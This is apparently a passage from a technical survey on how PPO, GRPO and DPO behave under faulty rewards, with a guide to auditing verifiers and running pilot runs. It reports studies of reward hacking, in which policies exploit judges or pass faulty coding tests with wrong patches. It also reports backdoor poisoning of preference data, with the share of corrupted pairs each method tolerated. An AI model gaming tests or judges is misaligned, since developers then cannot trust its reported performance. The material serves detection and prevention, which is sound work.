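The 72% figure also makes PPO look more tolerant than it is. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the policy for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, although it later fell as the responses grew too long to finish. Accurate rewards therefore gave only 5.6 points more accuracy than rewards that ignored the answer, and flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lost 3.8 of those points. MATH-500 is also a doubtful test for this model family,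 because *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to leaked questions.

Changing the model had a far larger effect than 40% flips. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% of questions flipped, even though J was 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) suggests that the outcome depends on how well a model already handles the task. Qwen and Llama both improved on some logic tasks with random rewards, but neither gained much from faulty rewards on harder ones.

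Lv and colleagues also ran PPO with learned reward models on open-ended questions. Training with a reward model of 85% test accuracy gave a net win rate only 4 points higher than training with a 75% model, a difference that is hard to tell from a tie with 200 test prompts. A 65% model produced a clearly worse policy. They did not run DPO or GRPO with these reward models, so the apparent threshold between 65% and 75% accuracy may be specific to PPO.

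### DPO against a separate reward model

DPO fits the policy directly to preference pairs, whereas PPO optimises the policy against a reward model fitted to those pairs. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out which method does better when either the policy or the reward model is too limited to represent the truth. It assumes perfect optimisation and unlimited pairs that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it scores a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

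| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the ideal policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Reward-model method at least as good, and online DPO may not close the gap | Either can win, depending on how good a reward each one learns |

If the two models are limited in exactly the same way, offline DPO and the reward-model method perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. If one model is more limited than the other, either method can perform better.

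The bottom-left result is the surprising one, because DPO has correct data and still loses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. There are three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to

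$$e^{\theta},\quad e^{-\theta},\quad 1$$

It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. Making A more likely necessarily makes B, the best response, less likely.

Suppose almost all the pairs compare A with C. DPO's implicit reward gap between them is $\beta\theta$ and the true gap is 1, so DPO settles near $\theta = 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, the probabilities become 50.7%, 18.6% and 30.7%, and the average reward falls to 1.88. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model and the same KL penalty moves $\theta$ the other way, to about −0.33, and raises the average reward to 2.13. If most pairs had compared A with B instead, DPO would also have moved $\theta$ in the right direction.

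So DPO can make a policy worse even when no labels are corrupted, simply because of which responses are compared. The example has one parameter, while a real language model has billions, and it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Gopalan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from a modified DPO, which adds a correction term to each response's implicit reward. The term is restricted so that it accounts only for what the policy can't represent. After training with this method on UltraFeedback, a Llama-3.1-8B model scored 39.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before training. The comparison did not include PPO.

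Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be limited than the reward model. A reward model only has to give a finished response one score, while a policy trained with DPO has to build the same information into its probabilities at every token, accounting for all the ways the response might continue.

They also prove that DPO can need more data. If only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, the error after $n$ pairs can shrink as fast as $k \log d / n$ for a reward model, but no faster than $d/n$ for DPO. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, DPO would need about 2.4 times as many pairs, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that the reward model is fitted by searching for the best small set of features, which is not how developers train reward models. For a more practical estimator, the guarantee is too weak to prove an advantage at the sample sizes where the $d/n$ limit on DPO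 applies.

In small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, Shi and colleagues got results that agreed with the theory. They limited either the policy or the reward model by freezing part of it, and repeated each run with three seeds. The reward-model method beat online DPO when the policy was limited, but lost to it when the reward model was limited. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward grew as the number of pairs fell.

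In the theoretical case where DPO does better, it still learns from the true preferences while the other method uses a poor reward model, so the two don't really share a fault. If that reward model also labelled DPO's new pairs, as developers often arrange, its errors would affect DPO too.

### DPO and PPO on the same bad pairs

Ordinary preference data contains errors, so training two methods on identical pairs tests them on the same faulty signal, though at an unknown error rate. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods this way, using up to 60,908 pairs from each of several datasets. PPO outperformed DPO on all of them. On the dataset built from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, PPO improved on the supervised model and DPO did not. Without a corrected version of each dataset, nobody can tell how much of PPO's lead comes from handling errors better. PPO also trained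 on new responses it generated during training, which help even when the signal is accurate.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) suggests that fresh responses account for much of the difference between DPO and PPO. DPO produced a much safer model after the researchers removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, although removing the pairs with two safe responses made the model less helpful. Repeated rounds of DPO on new responses from the model, labeled by a learned reward model, made it about as safe as one trained with PPO.

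*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) examines preference pairs deliberately corrupted to plant a hidden behaviour. When the bad pairs were selected at random, corrupting about 4% to 5% of the data was enough to compromise both DPO and PPO. When they were chosen for their effect, about 0.5% was enough to compromise DPO. An earlier study had found that choosing the pairs did not make PPO any easier to corrupt.

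Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's separate reward-model stage reduces the effect of corrupted pairs. But the earlier study, which supplies much of the evidence on PPO, used a different rule to choose which pairs to corrupt, and a rule designed for PPO might do more damage. DPO's low threshold also applies only to hidden behaviours. DPO withstood far more plain label flips, and flipping a chosen 25% of pairs did as much damage as flipping a random 50%.

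### Effects of the update rule and of the signal

The kind of error can affect a single method's results more than switching between PPO and GRPO did in most of these experiments. When Cho and colleagues flipped 10% of DPO's labels at random, its accuracy on test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.3%. Flipping the same percentage based on response length reduced accuracy to 51.7%.

A few effects seem to come from the update rule. GRPO's normalisation gives extra weight to rare outcomes, whether they are right or wrong. PPO's critic can filter or distort the reward when $\lambda$ is below 1. DPO depends on which responses the dataset compares. By contrast, PPO and GRPO both failed in the dialogue experiment because the reward model rewarded long replies, and removing the critic did not help.

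The table grades each result partly on whether both methods faced the same fault.

| Methods | Fault | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | Reward model that overrates long replies | Both collapsed, GRPO about 50 steps sooner (Zhu and colleagues) | Moderate for the collapse, weak for the order: private data, one run each |
| PPO and GRPO | The model's own common answers used as labels | PPO 6 points ahead on one model, about level on three (Zhu and colleagues) | Weak: the order varies by model |
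| GRPO and Dr. GRPO | The model's own common answers used as labels | Dr. GRPO 9 points ahead on one model, 1 ahead on another, level on a third (Zhu and colleagues) | Weak, but isolates the normalisation |
| PPO and GRPO | Rewards flipped for whole questions | Same loss of signal in theory; PPO lost 3.8 points at 40% flips (Lv and colleagues) | Moderate for PPO on Qwen; no matched GRPO run |
| DPO and PPO | Natural errors in the same pairs | PPO ahead on every dataset (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*) | Good for overall quality, weak for sensitivity to errors |
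| DPO and PPO | Corrupted pairs, random selection | Both gave way at about 4% to 5% (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | Moderate: relies partly on an earlier study of PPO |
| DPO and PPO | Corrupted pairs, chosen for effect | DPO gave way at about 0.5%, PPO no sooner than with random pairs (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | Weak: different rules for choosing the pairs |
| DPO and reward-model methods | Policy or reward model too limited | When only one is limited, the method that relies on it does no better and can do worse (Shi and colleagues) | Strong as theory; experiments only on GPT-2 |
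| IPO, PPO and GRPO | Imperfect reward model for PPO and GRPO, prepared pairs for IPO | GRPO best (Reddy and colleagues) | Very weak: IPO had a different signal |

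## Testing the signal and choosing a method

Published comparisons don't show how the methods rank when the signal is faulty, so developers have to run their own tests. They can audit a few hundred responses to measure the signal's errors and do a short pilot run to see how those errors affect their policy. Either test may show that the signal needs repair before the choice of method matters.

### Auditing the signal

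Start with 200 training prompts and have the current policy write one response to each. Eight responses to each of 25 prompts would tell you much less. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured the errors of rule-based maths checkers on 24,998 groups of eight responses. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight responses carry about as much information about the error rate as

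$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

independent ones. At that correlation, 25 groups of eight are worth about 42 separate responses.

Two people should then grade each response without seeing the verifier's verdict. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a careful version of this, in which the verifier's settings, the responses and the sampling procedure are fixed before anyone looks at a human label, and a third expert settles disagreements and low-confidence cases.

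A stronger checker can replace people if it is nearly always right, as when a program runs a patch and compares its behaviour with that of a known fix. A judging model saves less labour than it seems to, because people still have to measure its errors. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested 56 pairings of a judge and a graded model on MMLU-Pro. Even under favourable assumptions, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings.

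Suppose the 200 grades come out like this:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right response | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Wrong response | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The false-negative rate is 12/120, or 10%, and the false-positive rate is 4/80, or 5%, so Youden's J is 0.85. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate and works well in small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

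Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, and $n$ is the number of right responses for the false-negative rate and wrong responses for the false-positive rate, not all 200. The false-negative rate could be from 5.8% to 16.7%, and the false-positive rate from 2.0% to 12.2%. The upper limits are 6.7 and 7.2 points above the estimates. Combining these distances as $\sqrt{6.7^2 + 7.2^2} \approx 9.8$ gives a lower limit for J of about 0.75. The same calculation with the two lower limits gives an upper limit of 0.90.

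A policy that is usually right needs a larger audit because fewer of its responses are wrong, and only wrong responses can reveal false positives. If 180 of the 200 responses were right and the verifier accepted one of the 20 wrong ones, the false-positive rate would again be 5%, but the interval would run from 0.9% to 23.6%. Even finding no false positives among 80 wrong responses is consistent with a rate of nearly 4%.

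J uses the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, which is 5% in the example. This is easy to confuse with the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which is 3.6% (4 of 112), and which some audits call the false-acceptance rate. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately, because verifiers with similar overall scores can err in opposite directions.

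Sampling the same number of responses from every group can make the overall estimate worse. Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the model's stated confidence and used 200 labels to estimate its accuracy. The typical error was 4.6 points with equal samples from each group and 2.5 with samples in proportion to group size. Plain random sampling would give about 2.8, so grouping is optional.

### Looking for patterns in the errors

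The next step is to sort the errors by topic, length, language, answer format and opening words, because an average can hide large differences between formats. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), one maths checker rejected 35.1% of equivalent answers involving square roots, while another rejected 0.2%. For answers that differed only in spacing, the first rejected 4.4% and the second 37.2%.

A random sample can miss a rare exploit. If a phrase that fools the verifier occurs in 1% of responses, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 sampled responses contains it. So the audit should also include deliberate tests, such as empty responses, stock openings and repetitions of the prompt.

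Checking whether a suspicious feature is more common in right or wrong responses may help predict how soon the model will exploit it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against a judge that gave a bonus for one known feature, such as self-praise. They compared the odds of the feature occurring in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. When the feature was about equally common in both, exploitation began as early as step 68. When its odds in good responses were roughly half those in poor ones, exploitation began after step 450. This evidence comes from only six runs, but the check needs no extra training. The conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues defined measures something similar and also helps to distinguish a likely plateau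 from a likely collapse.

### What to record

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol in their October 2026 survey. It is for published studies, but most of it is just as useful as an internal record:

| Subject | What to record |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Version and settings, including how it extracts answers; how often it gives a verdict; the separate grader for final tests |
| Verifier errors | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; whether errors look random or systematic; attempts to fool a judging model |
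| Training | True reward beside training reward; best and last checkpoints; success with one attempt and with several; variation between seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; control runs with random and format-only rewards; tests newer than the model; results by category |
| Labels from the policy's own answers | Accuracy of the resulting rewards as well as of the labels |
| Data | Checks of the reference answers; how the developer filtered examples from other models; verdicts and code |

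For stored preference pairs, the equivalent of the error rates is how often new annotators agree with the old labels, both overall and grouped by the difference in length between the two responses.

### Running a pilot

The pilot needs a measure of true reward that never enters training. Set aside some prompts and grade the policy's responses to them with people or a trusted checker that supplies no rewards. Use the same prompts at every checkpoint, because the standard error of a change in accuracy is then roughly

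$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{share of prompts whose result changed}}{\text{number of prompts}}}$$

If the answers to 20% of 400 prompts change from right to wrong or the reverse, the standard error of the change in score is 2.2 points, so a fall of 5 points is probably real. A separate set gives a fairer final test, because repeatedly choosing checkpoints on one set makes its scores too optimistic.

It is better to test the signal with the full-size policy if possible, because a smaller model may be unable to produce the response that exploits a fault, which would make the signal look safer than it is. A control run that rewards only the answer format is also worthwhile. If it improves the policy about as much as the real signal does, the policy is learning little more than the format from the real signal.

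The audit can't replace the pilot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. But they also cite a verifier that raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points, even though it was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
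| Proxy reward rises, true reward falls | Overoptimisation, or a false positive that the policy can trigger | High-scoring responses from early and late in the run |
| Proxy reward rises, true reward levels off | An exploit that doesn't interfere with the task | Phrases and formats that have become common |
| Responses suddenly grow | A reward that favours length | True reward of long and short responses to the same prompts |
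| Responses suddenly shrink | Empty or stock responses that fool a judge; collapse in online DPO | A few dozen responses, read by a person |
| Reward nears its maximum early | Easy prompts, or a verifier that accepts almost anything | True reward, which is high only in the first case |
| Most groups score alike, all rejected | Prompts too hard, or a verifier that rejects a whole format | Rejected responses that are right |
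| Most groups score alike, all accepted | Prompts too easy, or a widespread exploit | Accepted responses that are wrong |
| DPO loss falls but generated responses get worse | Memorised label errors, or drift towards unlabelled responses | Log probabilities of both responses in each pair |

Identical rewards within a group can be normal. In Xin's data, 65% to 67% of groups had them before any training, so a change in this share during the run is more informative than its level. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) recommends tracking the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If the verifier accepts $k$ of $G$ responses, this is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is largest when half the responses pass. GRPO already calculates it, so logging it adds almost no overhead.

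Many exploits are hard to spot in a single response. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares responses from different stages of training without seeing the true reward. Its best version located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average, while a monitor that looked at each step separately missed three of the six cases. There may also be earlier signs of exploitation. Beigi, Jin and Huang (*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, 2026) used coding tasks with exploitable tests and directly measured how well a policy could distinguish passing the tests from solving the task. This measure predicted later exploitation while visible cases were still rare.

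### Repeating the audit

A pilot run can end before the model starts exploiting the reward. In the six cases Wang and colleagues studied, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, so a 200-step pilot would have missed half of them. In five of the six, the exploit then became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. Faults can also spread much sooner. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50.

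A reasonable schedule is to run a full audit before training, at the end and whenever a symptom appears, and to check 50 new responses at steps 25 and 50 and every 50 steps after that. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of responses, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including it at least once. These intervals are a judgement based on a few small experiments, and a run with a higher learning rate needs more frequent checks.

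Old error rates can make a declining policy look like an improving one. The usual correction for an imperfect verifier, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to judging models, is

$$\text{true success rate} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate} - \delta_{\text{FP}}}{J}$$

In the example audit, this gives (0.56 − 0.05)/0.85 = 60%, which matches the human grades. If the acceptance rate later rises to 80%, the formula with the old error rates gives a success rate of 88%. But if the false-positive rate has grown to 70%, J is 0.2 and the true success rate has fallen to 50%.

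Differences this large occur between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one judge had a J of 0.38 on a Qwen model's biology answers and 0.09 on a Gemma model's. A policy may not change that much during training, but only a new audit can show whether it has.

### Three worked choices

The estimates below are for a 7-billion-parameter policy and use the earlier formulas for compute and memory. The tone case assumes responses of 500 tokens, including the prompt. The maths case assumes 1,000 updates on 512 rollouts of 2,000 tokens, and the coding case 500 updates on 128 rollouts of 32,000 tokens. The two online runs have no KL penalty.

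| Case and choice | Operations | Memory | Expected error at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone: DPO with adapters | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ per epoch | 15 GB plus activations | Two people disagree on 20% to 30% of pairs |
| Maths: GRPO | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 126 GB plus up to 134 GB of cache | Checker rejects 7% to 14% of right answers; at most 1% of accepted answers are wrong |
| Coding: PPO | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 238 GB plus 4.2 GB of cache per active rollout | 2% to 7% of accepted patches are wrong |

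#### Tone, from 60,000 stored pairs

DPO with low-rank adapters is the best starting point on a small budget. An epoch takes about two hours on a GPU like Beam's at the same utilisation, or ten hours on a card a fifth as fast. With small micro-batches, the run should fit on a 24 GB card.

A useful check before training is to have two people relabel 200 pairs without seeing the stored labels. Disagreement on a quarter of the pairs would be normal for a matter of taste. A more worrying result is that the stored labels favour the longer or more flattering response where the new annotators don't. In that case, collecting new labels will help more than changing the loss. Robust DPO is an option only if the errors look random and their rate is known.

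The main argument against this choice is that offline DPO achieved only about half of the possible improvement on chat in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. But online training would need a reward model or judge, which the policy might exploit. The closest evidence on tone is from Wang and colleagues, whose judge gave a bonus for phrases of blessing. The policy exploited this bonus by step 68 on medical questions but never did so on an instruction-following dataset.

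A short trial of semi-online DPO could reverse the choice. In the trial, a reward model trained on the stored pairs ranks new responses every 10 training steps. If people prefer the resulting model to the offline one in at least 114 of 200 blind comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate excludes 50%, and fresh pairs are worth the extra generation if the budget allows.

#### Maths with answer matching

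GRPO suits this case because the verifier takes little compute and 512 rollouts per update are feasible. If generation takes 70% to 85% of the time, the run needs roughly 85 to 170 GPU-hours at Beam's training speed. Four 80 GB GPUs are a sensible minimum if the model has a compact cache like Llama-3-8B's. Groups of eight rollouts are large enough if the developer first removes problems that the policy always or never solves.

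Most of the expected errors are false negatives, and the checker's settings are the first thing to fix. Xin compared several checkers with human labels on a sample that deliberately included many disagreements. On small numerical answers, exact text matching was right 76% of the time, while a checker that parses numbers was right 99% of the time. On answers ending in a full stop, the number parser was right 75% of the time and text matching 84%. A model that rechecks rejected answers can recover more of the correct ones, but it can also introduce false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite one such combination that gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

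Wrong reference answers count against the choice. The remedy is to clean them, since changing the algorithm helped little in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

PPO becomes the better choice if it outperforms the chosen method at the batch size the developer can run. This is most likely if long responses limit each update to a few dozen rollouts. The comparison should give both methods the same number of rollouts and at least two seeds. Switching is justified only if PPO's lead on held-out problems is larger than the difference between seeds.

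#### Long coding tasks with incomplete tests

Here PPO with a full-size critic is the better first choice, with $\lambda$ close enough to 1 that the final outcome still affects the advantage estimates. Only about a hundred long rollouts fit in an update, and a critic helped most under these conditions in the terminal experiments of Wei and colleagues. The cache for all 128 rollouts would take 537 GB, so a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs would have to generate them in waves. The sandboxes also need many CPUs.

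The tests need repair before training with either method. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) now checks every suspected exploit by running it against the reference fix. This lowered the measured share of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks that accept a wrong patch from just over 28% to 22.4%. When a stronger model searched for exploits, the share was 57.8%, so a policy may find more faults as it improves.

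Rajan estimates that far fewer of the accepted patches in actual training data were wrong, at 6.9%, 5.4% and 2.3% in three public datasets, although models rather than people made the final judgements. If tests accept 30% of all patches and 7% of those are wrong, the false-positive rate is only about 3%. That would be harmless if the errors were random, but a policy can learn to exploit a weakness that many tests share. Tests can also reject correct code, which an OpenAI audit cited by Rajan found in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks.

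The developer should run any new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch to confirm that it passes on the fix and fails on the patch. Rajan checked 61 cases in which a judging model had approved a new test as blocking an exploit, and found that 30 of the approvals were wrong. The checks cost only $46 and $27 in model fees for the first two datasets.

The evidence for using a critic comes from terminal runs with one seed, in which the critic could read the hidden tests. If the tests are faulty, such a critic may also learn to predict their mistakes, which could help the policy exploit them faster, though no experiment has tested this. The critic also takes up nearly half of the memory.

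GRPO becomes the better choice if the cluster can handle about 2,000 rollouts per update, a scale at which it matched PPO with less compute, or if a critic without access to the tests can't predict which attempts will succeed. If patches from late in the pilot use the same trick to pass the tests on many tasks, the tests should be repaired before any more training, because neither method corrects a reward that favours the trick.
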